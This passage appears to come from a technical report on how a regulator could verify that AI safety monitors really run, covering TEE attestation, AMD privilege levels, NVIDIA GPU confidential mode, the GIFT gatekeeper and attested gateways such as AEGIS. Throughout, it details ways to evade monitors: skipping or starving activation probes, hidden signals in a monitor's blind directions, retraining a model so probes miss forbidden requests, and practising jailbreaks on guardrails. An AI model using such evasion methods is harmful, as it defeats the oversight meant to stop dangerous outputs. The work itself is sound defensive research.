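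The reported overhead of below 1% covers only the checking and the evidence. It excludes the overhead of running the models inside a TEE, which the paper puts below 7% based on other benchmarks, and the judge model's computation, which a live service would also need. To sign evidence faster, KNOX has the virtual machine create a signing key when it starts, and a hardware attestation certifies the key. Each later signature takes about 0.1 ms, compared with roughly 4 ms for a hardware attestation on the same system.

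KNOX treats the host as untrusted, but the adversary it defines can manipulate only the outside sources that the executor reads. The paper assumes that the planner and executor are standard open-weight models from trusted public sources. Elsewhere it treats the model's developer as possibly malicious, even though the developer runs the process that generates the policy.

If the company is the adversary, it could train its planner to include in every plan an extra call that copies the customer's documents to the company's own storage. The executor would make the call at the expected point and the hashes would match, so the execution graph would record a permitted action.

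The regulator could catch this, because KNOX's evidence ties the manifest to the prompt and settings that produced it and includes a hash of the planner's weights. But the regulator would have to approve the planner and read the lists of permissions that the company supplies for each tool. Checking only that every action matched the manifest would not reveal the problem.

Duddu and colleagues also suggest that regulators could require the share of blocked actions to stay below some threshold before deployment. An operator that writes its own policy can meet such a threshold by permitting more actions. The regulator should therefore write the permissions itself, or at least approve them.

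The manifest also depends on receiving the user's real prompt. The regulator can supply the prompts in a sandbox, but in a live service the company's gateway passes them on, so someone has to compare the recorded prompt with what the customer typed.

Duddu and colleagues say KNOX can also handle ordinary chatbots, but in that case a judge of inputs and outputs replaces the manifest. There is then no exact comparison, and the result depends on how good the judge is.

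### Isolation inside one virtual machine

In all these designs, the monitoring code shares a TEE with the rest of the serving software, which might include an operating system, a GPU driver and a large inference runtime. If everything runs with the same privileges, one flaw in the runtime may let an attacker rewrite the monitor.

AMD SEV-SNP can divide a confidential virtual machine into four privilege levels, numbered 0 to 3. Asad and colleagues explain that the hardware stores separate read, write and execute permissions for each level on every 4-kilobyte page of memory. Level 0 starts with full access and sets the other levels' permissions, and no level can raise its own.

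The company could put its monitor at level 0 and run Linux and the serving software at level 2. An attacker who took over Linux then couldn't change the monitor's code or read its signing key. Level 0 usually holds a small program called the Secure VM Service Module (SVSM), which the hardware measures at launch. Some deployments omit the SVSM and run Linux at level 0, which is simpler but gives up this separation.

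*PS-UIE* (Mao and Chang, 2026) uses level 0 to check software after launch. Before Linux runs a program or shared library, it requests approval from a component at level 0. That component hashes the code, looks the hash up in a policy and records the decision in a log that it protects from Linux. A trusted third party signs the policy, a role that would suit a regulator or its auditor. The component also rejects superseded policies, so the company couldn't bring one back.

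The delay depends on how much code the component has to hash. Starting a 4-kilobyte program took about 1.1 times as long as usual, and starting a 1-megabyte program took about nine times as long. The delay occurs when a server starts programs or loads libraries, so it would have little effect on one that runs for weeks.

PS-UIE would need extending before it could cover a typical AI service. It checks compiled programs and libraries, but much AI software is written in Python scripts, which the interpreter reads as data. PS-UIE also depends on Linux to forward every request faithfully. An attacker who controlled the Linux kernel could skip the request and run the program anyway.

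A monitor at level 0 has the same weakness, because isolation protects its code but doesn't make the serving software call it. *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) notes that only one level can be active on a virtual processor at a time, and that the guest can ask the hypervisor to switch levels. A monitor that depends on this request won't run if the serving software never makes it. The hypervisor could also refuse the switch.

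One solution is to give only the monitor the key that signs responses. The serving software could still send a response the monitor hasn't examined, but that response would have no valid signature. This helps only if the customer's app rejects responses without one.

Even so, isolation would reduce the auditor's work. The serving software can't alter code at level 0, so an audit of the monitor's integrity can focus on that code. Mao and Chang's level-0 component has about 2,500 lines in addition to the existing service module, far less code than a whole Linux system.

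Intel TDX has no direct equivalent of these levels. Chantasantitam and colleagues report that the closest feature runs a second hypervisor inside the confidential virtual machine and adds a lot of overhead to each exit from it. They describe other research systems that work around this. Erebor uses Intel's memory-protection keys to confine a program, while TETD relies on the host's hypervisor to hide a protected component from the guest's operating system. TETD's approach would do little for the regulator if the company controlled that hypervisor.

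### Does a protected monitor judge well?

In the Proof-of-Guardrail experiments, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of only 0.56 on unsafe content. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged items that really are unsafe, with recall R, the share of unsafe items that the monitor flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

One open classifier, tested on one dataset, had a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.54. At those rates, about 46 of every 100 unsafe items would get through, and each could carry a valid proof that the guardrail had run. About 41 of every 100 flagged items would be harmless. The company's own classifier might do much better, but Jin and colleagues still warn developers not to advertise a proof of guardrail as proof of safety.

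Mathematical analysis can find some errors that ordinary testing misses. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) examines three toxic-text classifiers that its researchers trained. The method defines a region of harmful content and calculates exactly whether every point in it scores above the classifier's threshold. In every configuration tested, all three classifiers scored at least one point in the region below the threshold. This rules out a guarantee for those regions, but it doesn't necessarily give an attacker a working attack, because some of the points may not correspond to any sentence that a person could write.

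### Should the monitor be public or secret?

Publishing a monitor lets outsiders check it, but also lets attackers practise against it. They can try thousands of wordings on their own computers without the company noticing or closing their accounts. Keeping the monitor secret makes practice harder, but then outsiders can't examine the monitor that the regulator's hash identifies.

| What the company publishes | What an outsider can check | Who can practise on a private copy |
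|---|---|---|
| Code and weights | How the monitor works and how accurate it is | Anyone |
| Code only | Whether the code calls the monitor and obeys its verdict | The company |
| Hashes only | Whether the monitor has changed | The company |

The last column matters because the company may be the adversary. Jin and colleagues warn that a malicious developer could jailbreak a public guardrail, for example to make a financial agent give misleading advice with a valid proof attached. Keeping the monitor secret from customers doesn't prevent this if the company wrote the monitor or holds a copy.

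Jin and colleagues propose keeping guardrails public and having users insist on ones that the research community recognises as best practice. This would help users who can't judge a guardrail themselves, and researchers could keep testing the recommended ones. But attackers could still practise against public guardrails, and a few widely adopted ones would be attractive targets.

### When a public monitor is an advantage

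For one kind of attack, a public monitor can make the defence possible. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) considers adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves, and activation monitors that read only some directions in a model's internal vectors. In the small model GPT-2, one such monitor was blind to 640 of 768 dimensions.

Suppose the monitor is a matrix M, and a hidden signal δ is added to its input x. If Mδ = 0, the monitor's output doesn't change, because M(x + δ) = Mx. A malicious adapter can therefore respond to δ without the monitor detecting the signal. Looking for suspicious activity in these blind directions, where Mδ = 0, doesn't help, because honest adapters use them too.

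Dahlem and Vieira therefore require the publisher to build the adapter so that it receives only what the monitor can read. The adapter reads the model's state through a matrix A, and the publisher must choose A = CM for some matrix C. A signal δ that is hidden from the monitor (Mδ = 0) is then hidden from the adapter too, because Aδ = CMδ = 0. The publisher gives a zero-knowledge proof that A = CM, which reveals neither A nor C. Producing a proof took 6.4 to 48 seconds, and checking one took less than 0.35 seconds.

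The proof rules out one class of hidden channel but does not show that the model behaves safely. The main design also needs a public base model, which the company in the example may not have, and it doesn't cover what a compromised server loads, although attestation could provide some evidence of that.

### Testing a secret monitor

Another option is to publish the code around the classifier but keep its weights secret. Someone still has to test the classifier, and *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this when neither side trusts the other.

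The auditor and regulator first agree on test code and a set of test questions. The auditor loads these into a TEE in encrypted form, and the company loads its encrypted model. The TEE runs the test and releases only an overall score and an attestation that links the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The auditor never sees the weights, and the company can't train the model to pass the test because it never sees the questions.

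When the model later serves customers, another TEE checks that its hash matches the audited version's. Each response comes with an attestation that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit score. A customer who receives a harmful answer can give this evidence to a regulator to show that the audit missed something.

Schnabl and colleagues tested complete language models, but a regulator could test a classifier the same way. For example, it could prepare a secret set of Portuguese requests for weapons advice and require the classifier to flag 95% of them.

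The prototype was expensive because it ran an 8-billion-parameter model on ordinary processors inside AWS Nitro Enclaves. Processing 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) cost $5.80, about 2.2 times the $2.61 it cost on similar processors without an enclave and 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a GPU. The paper's summary gives 21.7 instead of 48, but by the paper's own prices, 21.7 is the ratio between the processors without an enclave and the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a GPU with trusted hardware to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

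A secret test has other limits. A good average score doesn't show how well the classifier would work against an attacker who keeps changing tactics, so the auditor would also need people to attack the classifier. If the company can repeat the audit as often as it likes, it can use the scores to tune the classifier to the hidden questions. If someone breaks the TEE, the company's weights and the auditor's questions may leak.

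To stop the company from practising on a private copy, the regulator could supply a monitor that the company has never seen. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes a confidential virtual machine that parties who distrust each other can share. Each party's component has its own memory, and the components can communicate only through channels that a policy permits.

However, the isolation controls which channels exist, not what passes through them, so a dishonest monitor could encode parts of a customer's conversation in its verdicts. Because the company runs the service, it could also learn about the monitor by submitting as many answers as it likes and seeing which ones the monitor blocks. The regulator would have to limit these queries or replace the monitor regularly, and each replacement would need a new approved hash.

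## Can a monitor be isolated on the GPU that runs the model?

A classifier that reads text can run on an ordinary processor, but an activation probe depends on the GPU, because the vectors it reads exist in plaintext only in the GPU's memory. The regulator therefore needs evidence about the GPU, which Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP don't protect by themselves.

A GPU works by running small programs called GPU kernels, which are unrelated to the kernel of an operating system. To produce one token, the serving engine dispatches a long series of them. One multiplies matrices, another adds vectors, and the last few choose the token. A simple probe can be one more GPU kernel that computes a score:

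s = w · h + b

Here h is the activation vector, and w and b are numbers learned in training. The probe flags the answer if s exceeds a threshold. The probe can't locate h on its own, so the serving engine has to supply the memory addresses for reading h, w and b and for writing s.

### How NVIDIA protects the GPU

NVIDIA first offered a confidential computing mode on its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and kept it in the newer Blackwell generation. The mode works only alongside a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how it works from patents, NVIDIA's open-source drivers and experiments on an H100. It has five main parts:

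1. On-chip key. NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each GPU's fuses. According to Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, it destroys all other copies during manufacture.
2. Measured boot. The GPU's security processors start one after another, and each runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The GPU then mixes a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs its attestation reports.
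3. Firewall. The GPU blocks the host from a protected region of its memory and from most of its control registers.
4. Secure session. The NVIDIA driver in the virtual machine and a processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret. From it they derive 44 keys on an H100, for different channels and directions.
5. Encrypted transfers. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts data and places it in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies the data into its protected region and decrypts it there. Results return the same way, and a counter in the encryption makes a replayed message fail.

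Inside the protected region, the GPU runs unencrypted code on unencrypted data, so a probe running on the GPU can read activations at full speed. Nertney explains that NVIDIA leaves the memory in the GPU's package unencrypted because it considers that memory safe from common physical attack tools.

Large models need several GPUs, and activations then cross the NVLink connections between them. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) reports that Blackwell encrypts this traffic but Hopper's eight-GPU mode does not. Gu and colleagues warn that someone who can tap these links may be able to read or alter the data. A dishonest company that owns its Hopper servers might therefore change an activation vector on its way to the GPU that holds the probe.

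The regulator should check which features a particular release supports. In a 2023 paper, Nertney described encrypted transfers between H100s but warned that early releases might not support everything in the paper. Nertney and Mandakolathur say used-up session keys are replaced automatically, but NVIDIA release notes list key replacement as not yet supported in Blackwell's single-GPU mode.

### What the GPU's report covers

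The GPU's attestation report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a measured component, such as firmware or a configuration. The report also identifies the driver and the GPU's start-up firmware. As Gu and colleagues describe, the verifier uses these identifiers to fetch reference values that NVIDIA publishes, then compares the hashes with them. NVIDIA measures selected registers that matter for security, because hashing all of the GPU's memory would be impractical.

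None of this documentation lists the customer's GPU kernels among the measured components. In Nertney and Mandakolathur's account, programs can run on the GPU only after attestation has succeeded, so the report probably can't cover those kernels. The reference values also come from NVIDIA, so they can't include a probe that the AI company wrote. A valid report shows that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode with known firmware, but not whether the company ever ran a probe.

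The regulator has to get evidence about the probe from the processor's side. GPU kernels start out as files in the virtual machine, so its measurement can cover the kernels, the serving engine that dispatches them, and the probe's weights. The measurement must also cover the code that checks the GPU. Gu and colleagues note that after the checks, the user can choose to switch the GPU into its ready state. In the example, that user is the company. Unless the regulator examines the code that makes this choice, the company could write it to accept a GPU whose report had failed.

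### What outsiders can't inspect

Even a careful regulator has to take much of the GPU's design on trust. NVIDIA has published some of its driver code, but the firmware and the main CUDA software, which programs use to access the GPU, remain closed. For example, Gu and colleagues could not establish which of two on-chip processors produces the attestation report, because an NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents point to different ones. This uncertainty doesn't affect security, because both processors are inside the protected boundary.

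The researchers tested the firewall by reading 4.2 million register positions from the host's side. With confidential mode off, 7.94% returned a value other than zero or an error, compared with 0.02%, or 1,042 positions, with it on. NVIDIA has not published a description of what most of its registers do.

Gu and colleagues also examined six paths by which data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU. NVIDIA built the mode on top of older software, and each path has its own format and protection. The path for management commands encrypts each command but not the pointer to the next one. A hostile host could change these pointers to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The signals that mark the end of memory erasure are unprotected. Gu and colleagues describe the result as a partial loss of integrity. They did not demonstrate a takeover of the GPU. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

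The path that matters most for a probe carries GPU kernels and the memory addresses they use. The CUDA software handles this path, and because that software is closed-source, Gu and colleagues could only infer how it should protect the data. They also tested only one H100 at a time, so their results provide little evidence about Blackwell or about links between GPUs.

### Who chooses the GPU kernels?

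Suppose NVIDIA's protections work exactly as intended. Nertney and Mandakolathur give their purpose as keeping the host from reading or altering the code and data in the virtual machine. The virtual machine itself has full control of the GPU, and Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of it also undermines the GPU's protection. The serving engine and the probe normally share this virtual machine and its driver. Whoever controls the engine can:

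- leave the probe out of the series of GPU kernels;
- give it the address of some harmless vectors;
- overwrite w with zeros, so that every answer scores b;
- replace the score before any other program reads it.

The GPU's report stays the same in every case. The virtual machine's measurement helps only if the auditor has read the serving engine's code and found no way to do any of this. AMD's privilege levels can isolate a monitor's code from the engine in the virtual machine's memory, but they don't divide the GPU's memory, where the probe runs.

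Auditing would be hard even if the company were honest. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts 146,000 lines of code and 31 published vulnerabilities in vLLM, a popular open-source serving engine. PyTorch, on which such engines depend, adds 2.4 million lines. Developers made about 7,500 changes to vLLM in a year, or 20 a day, so a regulator that insisted on approving every version would soon fall behind.

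Shi and colleagues also showed that an attacker can misuse a GPU without running any malicious kernel, by giving genuine kernels the wrong memory addresses. They used a known vulnerability in an old version of vLLM to replace the function that locates each customer's stored context in GPU memory. The new function always returned the first customer's context. Two test users, Alice and Bob, each sent a greeting containing their own name, and both replies greeted Alice. An operator could use the same method to make a genuine probe read another conversation.

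### Taking the GPU away from the serving engine

One remedy is to put a smaller program, or the hardware itself, in charge of the GPU. Gu and colleagues trace the early attempts. Graviton, a 2018 design, required changes to the GPU's command processor. NVIDIA's hardware is closed, so Graviton's designers could test it only in emulation. Honeycomb, from 2023, needed no new hardware. It analysed GPU programs as they loaded to rule out illegal memory accesses. Such a check could stop another GPU kernel from overwriting the probe's weights, but it would not make the serving engine launch the probe or stop the engine from passing it permitted but irrelevant data.

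GIFT, which Shi and colleagues published in August 2026, checks each GPU kernel launch while the service is running, to keep customers' data apart when they share a server. A program of about 5,600 lines has sole control of the GPUs, and the serving engine must request each launch through it. Shi and colleagues call this program the GIFT monitor, but "gatekeeper" describes it better because it doesn't evaluate content as a safety monitor does.

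The gatekeeper first registers the GPU kernels that the model needs, and later refuses to launch any others. Each customer's device encrypts the prompt with a key that only the customer and the gatekeeper hold. The engine can still decide which requests to batch together and where to put their data, because it doesn't need to read the text to do so. When the engine requests a launch, the gatekeeper decrypts the data and passes it to the GPU. The gatekeeper encrypts each new token with the right customer's key before the engine receives it.

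The gatekeeper records who owns each segment of GPU memory so that it can use the right key. Suppose a matrix has 100 rows, each holding one customer's vector of 8,192 numbers, and a GPU kernel adds another matrix to it. Row 7 of both matrices must belong to the same customer, who then owns row 7 of the result. If the engine substitutes another customer's row, the gatekeeper rejects the kernel launch.

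By recording the owner of each row instead of each number, Shi and colleagues reduce the tracking operations for one typical GPU kernel from 7 × B × H to 2 × B + 1, where B is the number of rows and H is their length. With 100 rows of 8,192 numbers, that is 201 operations instead of 5.7 million. The gatekeeper runs these operations on the main processor while the GPU is busy with earlier work.

People have to write these ownership rules by hand. The researchers then translate each GPU kernel into C++ and use a tool that explores the program's possible paths to confirm that the rule misses no data flow. They have done this for 29 families of kernels, enough for several common open models. If a kernel's source is unavailable, people have to infer its rule from sampled inputs and outputs, which may miss some data flows.

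The basic version of GIFT assumes that the operating system and hypervisor are honest. GIFT-CC drops this assumption. It runs the gatekeeper in a confidential virtual machine with NVIDIA's protected GPUs and leaves the serving engine outside. It is designed for a case close to the regulator's, in which the provider's administrator may be the attacker. Customers can attest the gatekeeper before they send it anything.

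The regulator benefits because the serving engine no longer needs approval. The company could change vLLM 20 times a day without changing the gatekeeper's hash. GIFT-CC keeps about 3.6 million lines of vLLM and its dependencies out of the trusted computing base, but the gatekeeper is only a small part of what remains. The base also includes a cut-down Linux kernel of about a million lines, a CUDA driver of 1.4 million lines and the closed-source CUDA runtime, whose length the researchers list as unknown.

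Shi and colleagues exclude side channels and denial of service. They also say NVIDIA's mode protects NVLink traffic, but according to NVIDIA's current description, that isn't true of Hopper's eight-GPU mode. They tested GIFT-CC on a single H100, so their experiments didn't test this.

### What a safety probe would need

Shi and colleagues also exclude the integrity of the model's results, because they assume users can detect badly wrong answers. This exclusion matters more here, because a user who asks for weapons advice and gets it will not report that the probe failed to run.

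| What the serving engine tries | Does GIFT stop it? |
|---|---|
| Launch a GPU kernel that nobody registered | Yes |
| Give the probe another customer's vectors along with this customer's | Yes |
| Leave the probe out | No |
| Give the probe vectors from the same customer's earlier question | No |
| Return an answer that the probe flagged | No |

The fourth row shows why ownership records aren't enough. Suppose a customer asks about cooking on Monday and about nerve agents on Tuesday. The engine has kept Monday's encrypted tokens, so it can run the model on them again, run the probe on the resulting vectors, and then return Tuesday's answer. All the ownership checks pass because everything belongs to the same customer.

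An adapted gatekeeper would have to record the request, token and layer each vector came from, as well as its owner. It would also need a description of the model's correct sequence of GPU kernels, or the engine could skip a step or feed an altered vector into the right layer. When the engine reuses stored context from an earlier request, the gatekeeper would have to keep the vector records with that context. It should also hash the weights of the model and the probe as it loads them, and reject later attempts to overwrite them.

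GIFT's gatekeeper is a good place to enforce the verdict, because the customer can't read a token until the gatekeeper has encrypted it with the customer's key. The gatekeeper could encrypt a token only if the probe had scored the vector behind it and the score was below the threshold. GIFT also prevents one stream of GPU work from overwriting memory while another stream reads it, which would stop the engine from swapping h at the last moment.

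The design would also affect other monitors. If the engine and the company's gateway handle only encrypted text, an ordinary input or output classifier can't work there. The company would have to move all its content monitors behind the gatekeeper and set a rule for when the gatekeeper may reveal a flagged conversation to the company's investigators.

This extension looks feasible because GIFT has already shown that a small program can check every launch with little overhead. However, its rules do not check whether the engine ran the right computation, which is what the regulator wants to know. Until someone has built the extension and others have tried to break it, the regulator should treat the serving engine and the probe as one program and have an auditor review both.

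A separate protected server could avoid the problem by recomputing the vectors. It would hold its own copy of the model, process the finished prompt and answer in one pass, and run the probe on the resulting vectors, so the original serving engine could not control which vectors the probe read. The company would have to pay for the extra pass, but it could reduce the expense by checking only a random sample of answers. Someone would still have to show that the answer the server processed was the one the customer received.

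### What does protection cost?

On Hopper, transfers between the processor and the GPU used to be the main bottleneck. Nertney put their speed at about 4 gigabytes per second in 2023, because the main processor could not encrypt any faster. Work that stayed on the GPU ran at normal speed. Shi and colleagues' tests on an H100 separate the cost of NVIDIA's mode from the cost of the gatekeeper:

| Serving engine on one H100 | GIFT-CC's throughput loss against no protection | GIFT-CC's throughput loss against NVIDIA's mode alone |
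|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Up to 3.2% | Up to 1.7% |
| DistServe | Up to 6.7% | Up to 2.4% |
| With speculative decoding | Up to 10.7% | Up to 2.1% |

Speculative decoding, in which a method that needs less computation drafts tokens for the main model to check, increases traffic between the processor and the GPU. The gatekeeper itself adds little overhead in any of these tests. A version that also tracked the origin of each vector would add more, but nobody has measured how much.

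*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same server with and without confidential-computing protection. A well-configured service lost about 1% to 3% of its throughput, including around 1.5% for a large model on four B200 GPUs and 3% on eight. Standard serving software without the researchers' changes could lose 30% to 40%. Training on eight GPUs lost 10% to 13% because the GPUs exchange so much encrypted data. The researchers did not test whether the protection holds. Both work at Confidential.ai, which probably has a commercial interest in low figures.

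Most of the avoidable loss comes from launching GPU kernels one at a time. Each launch takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode because the command travels through an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that simulates producing one token for each of eight requests, with about 181 launches. Confidential mode increased its running time from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the program recorded all the launches in advance and submitted them as a single CUDA graph, confidential mode added only 4% to the running time.

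A probe that joins this graph should therefore add little time to each step. Launching it separately would add at least 12 microseconds per step, and about 31 on the eight-GPU server. GIFT's gatekeeper approves launches one by one, but the good Blackwell figures depend on submitting a whole step at once as a CUDA graph, so the gatekeeper would have to be adapted to check a complete graph.

The GPU can copy only a limited volume of activations to a probe elsewhere in the virtual machine. Suppose each activation vector has 8,192 two-byte numbers and the model has 80 layers. One layer produces 16 kilobytes per token, and all 80 produce 1.3 megabytes. If the GPU processed 10,000 tokens a second, prompts included, a probe that reads every layer would need 13 gigabytes a second, which is more than the roughly 10 gigabytes a second that Asad and Grunseid measured for encrypted transfers. A probe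 that reads a single layer would need only 0.16 gigabytes a second, but it would depend on the serving engine to copy the right vectors.

### When the model changes

An activation probe can also fail without tampering, when the company updates its model. The probe reads the model's internal vectors, whose meaning depends on the particular weights. A text classifier avoids this problem because it reads ordinary language, which stays the same after an update.

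In a toy model whose vectors have two numbers, requests for weapons advice produce h = (3, 0). The probe has w = (1, 0), b = 0 and a threshold of 2, so it scores these requests at 3 and flags them. The company then retrains the model, and the same requests produce h = (0, 3). The probe scores them at 0 and lets them through. Its code, weights and threshold have not changed, so their hashes still match the ones the regulator approved.

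In practice, a small update may leave the probe almost as accurate as before, while a large one may make it useless. The company and the regulator can find out only by testing the probe again on the new model. Compressing the weights into a shorter number format or adding an adapter of the kind Dahlem and Vieira examined also changes the vectors, so the probe needs a new test after either.

A dishonest company could exploit this by training the model until forbidden requests no longer moved the vectors in the direction of w, while the answers stayed the same. The regulator would still see a genuine GPU and a serving engine that ran an approved probe on every token.

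The regulator should therefore approve the model and the probe as a pair, rather than keep separate lists of acceptable hashes. The approval should also name the layer that the probe reads, the number format and any adapters. The measured start-up code can then block any other combination. To catch a model trained to evade its probe, the auditor needs test requests that the company hasn't seen, and must rerun them each time the company changes the model.

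## Can a small attested gateway stand in for protecting the whole server?

An input or output classifier needs only text, so the company doesn't have to run it inside the serving engine. It could put the classifier in an attested gateway, a small program that runs in a TEE and relays prompts and answers. The engine and the model would stay outside the TEE on ordinary GPUs, and the regulator wouldn't have to approve the engine's code.

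A small gateway is attractive mainly because an auditor has much less code to read. The trusted part of AEGIS, a gateway that Xie and colleagues published in June 2026, has 851 lines, compared with 146,000 in vLLM. But AEGIS only relays text, and a gateway that also monitors the text needs a classifier and something to run it on.

### Where to put the monitor

| Placement | What it can read | What it can block | Who administers it |
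|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's device | Prompts, answers and tool calls | Sending a prompt, showing an answer or running a tool | The customer or the app's developer |
| Beside the serving process | Text going to and from the engine | Prompts and answers | The company, which can stop the program but can't alter it without changing the hash |
| Network processor | Packets, usually encrypted, and parts of the host's memory | Packets and connections | Usually the machine's owner |

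A monitor on the customer's device can stop a dangerous tool call just before it runs. This works for customers who want protection, but a customer who wants weapons advice can remove the monitor.

A gateway beside the serving process, often called a sidecar, checks text before it leaves the company. *ACLE-MCP* (2026) describes a similar gate for AI agents that use remote tools. It allows the gate to be a sidecar, a gateway or several other things, provided nothing can reach the tool by another path. A monitor for answers likewise requires that no answer can leave the company without passing through the gateway.

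A network processor is a small computer on the server's network card, with its own cores, memory and operating system. *SADRA* (2026), an access-control design for data centres that share hardware over a network, points out that such a card can check every remote request and that the host can't alter the checks. Those are two of the three requirements for a reference monitor.

However, the card's settings determine whether the host's traffic can bypass it. *SkimROOT* (2025), a paper on filtering physics data with NVIDIA's BlueField-3 card, describes one mode in which the card handles all traffic to and from the host, and another in which the card acts as a separate server and the host's traffic can bypass it. The regulator would need evidence of which mode the company had chosen.

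The card is also a poor place for a large classifier. BlueField-3 has 16 Arm cores and 32 gigabytes of memory. According to *Towards Simple Models of Complex SmartNICs* (2026), its switching hardware handles 400 gigabits per second but supports few operations. The paper also describes the programmable cores in the traffic's path as weak and places the Arm cores off the fast path. The card would also need the keys to each encrypted connection to read any text. It is better suited to blocking all outbound traffic except the gateway's, which would close some paths around the monitor. NVIDIA says its cards can enforce such firewall rules on encrypted traffic.

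NVIDIA also offers Argus, which reads parts of the host's memory from the card and compares hashes of running programs with a list of expected hashes. NVIDIA lists security products from Check Point and Palo Alto Networks that use it. Argus probably can't inspect a gateway in a confidential virtual machine, because devices can't read the machine's private memory, but it could monitor an engine outside the TEE.

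Whether this helps the regulator depends on who owns the servers. According to NVIDIA, cloud providers program BlueField-4 through a separate management port that tenants can't reach. In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 systems, the card controls all network traffic to and from each node. A cloud host could therefore enforce a rule against an AI company that rents its machines. A company that owns its machines also controls the management port, so it could change the rule itself.

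A network tap is a simpler device that copies traffic but can't block it. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes using taps to collect evidence and then checking random samples on computers cut off from other networks.

### A router that the customer checks first

AEGIS addresses a different problem from the regulator's. Many AI agents reach models through API routers, which forward requests to several model providers. A router normally decrypts all the traffic it forwards, so its operator can copy passwords or alter a command that the agent is about to run. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) cites a study that examined 428 routers and found malicious code inserted into tool calls and one theft from a researcher's test wallet.

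Xie and colleagues treat the router's operator as the adversary and assume that the model provider is honest. They put only the code that handles the text in an AWS Nitro enclave and leave accounts, scheduling and billing on the operator's host. A request then goes through five steps:

1. A small program on the customer's device requests a fresh attestation from the enclave. Xie and colleagues call this program the "sidecar", although it runs on the customer's side and not beside the serving process.
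2. The program makes the usual checks on the attestation and the connection. If any of them fails, it sends nothing.
3. If the checks pass, it sends the prompt to the enclave over the encrypted connection.
4. The enclave asks the host which provider and account to use. The host replies with names, and the enclave looks up the address in its own measured list.
5. The enclave forwards the prompt unchanged, streams the answer back and reports the token counts to the host.

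The host's control channel has 18 fields, none of which can carry the prompt, the answer or a network address. The tested version had three permitted destinations, so the host's choice among them could convey at most log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits per request.

Some attested gateways let the customer verify a signature only after the answer arrives. By then, a dishonest operator may already have read the prompt, and an agent may have acted on the beginning of a streamed answer.

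Xie and colleagues prove three security claims about AEGIS, each of which depends on assumptions about the hardware, the network and the program:

| Claim | Hardware and network assumptions | Program assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The operator can't tell which of two prompts the customer sent, if both produce the same visible sizes, timing and other metadata | Correct execution, secret memory, unforgeable attestation and secure connections on both sides | It reveals nothing more about the text to the host |
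| The provider receives the exact request, and the customer accepts only the exact, complete answer | Correct execution and secure connections on both sides | It copies every byte unchanged |
| Readable text reaches only listed providers | Correct execution and a secure connection to the provider, with honest certificate authorities | It takes every destination from its own list |

Two further results link the running program to source code that the operator has signed and published in a public log. Xie and colleagues support the program assumptions with tests and code review, but have not proved them. They exclude physical attacks and side channels. The metadata condition in the first claim is a limitation because earlier research reconstructed text from the sizes and timing of encrypted streamed answers, and a router's operator can easily collect both.

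The small program seems practical to review. When Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in isolated test versions, one AI coding agent found eight and another found all ten, with no false alarms on the clean version. This was a small pilot, and a dishonest author would hide a fault more carefully. The relay added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, including 2.0 from the protected boundary. A 4-megabyte request took 183 milliseconds longer.

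### Turning the relay into a monitor

The company would have to add a classifier to a relay like AEGIS, and the proofs would then no longer apply as they stand. The program would either pass an answer on unchanged or block it, and a block reveals something about the text to anyone who can observe it.

The classifier would also make the trusted part much larger. Xie and colleagues gave their enclave two virtual processors and 3 gibibytes of memory. A classifier with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 gigabytes for its weights alone, even at one byte per parameter. The company could run it slowly on ordinary processors in a larger TEE or quickly on a GPU in confidential mode. Either way, the auditor has to review a second inference runtime, though it could be simpler than the main engine and change less often because it serves one fixed model.

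The gateway could instead call a classifier in another TEE, but it must then verify that TEE's attestation. Jin and colleagues' guardrail system did not do this check when it requested verdicts from an outside service. Xie and colleagues outline a gateway that forwards text only to a program with an approved measurement, but they have not built it.

If a classifier checks only complete answers, a streamed answer has to be held back until the model finishes. In live tests by Wang and Tian, the first part of an answer arrived after about 1.3 seconds and the whole answer after about 3.3. Holding the answer back would therefore delay the first text the customer sees by about two seconds, plus the time the classifier takes. Checking the answer in pieces shortens the wait, but some of it may reach the customer before the classifier flags the rest.

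In the example, the company runs both the gateway and the model, so the regulator can't assume the provider is honest. The gateway can't stop the model's server from keeping copies of prompts, but it can ensure that a customer connected to it receives only text it has released, whatever the server sends.

A customer of AEGIS wants a genuine gateway and refuses to use any other, but someone looking for weapons advice would be glad to find a server that fails the check. The regulator therefore can't rely on customers to refuse unmonitored service.

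### A signed record of each request

AEGIS protects the live connection but gives the customer no portable receipt to show a regulator later. Wang and Tian's gateway produces one. Its attested part, the mediation runtime, chooses among several providers under rules the customer sets in a contract. The contract specifies the acceptable providers and models, which of them the runtime may try first, and which failures allow it to try another, and it includes a price list. The operator signs its own policy, and the runtime does only what both documents permit.

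Suppose a contract names provider A first and allows B only after a temporary failure such as a timeout. The customer's software accepts a result from B if A timed out, but rejects it if the gateway went straight to B, even though the contract lists B.

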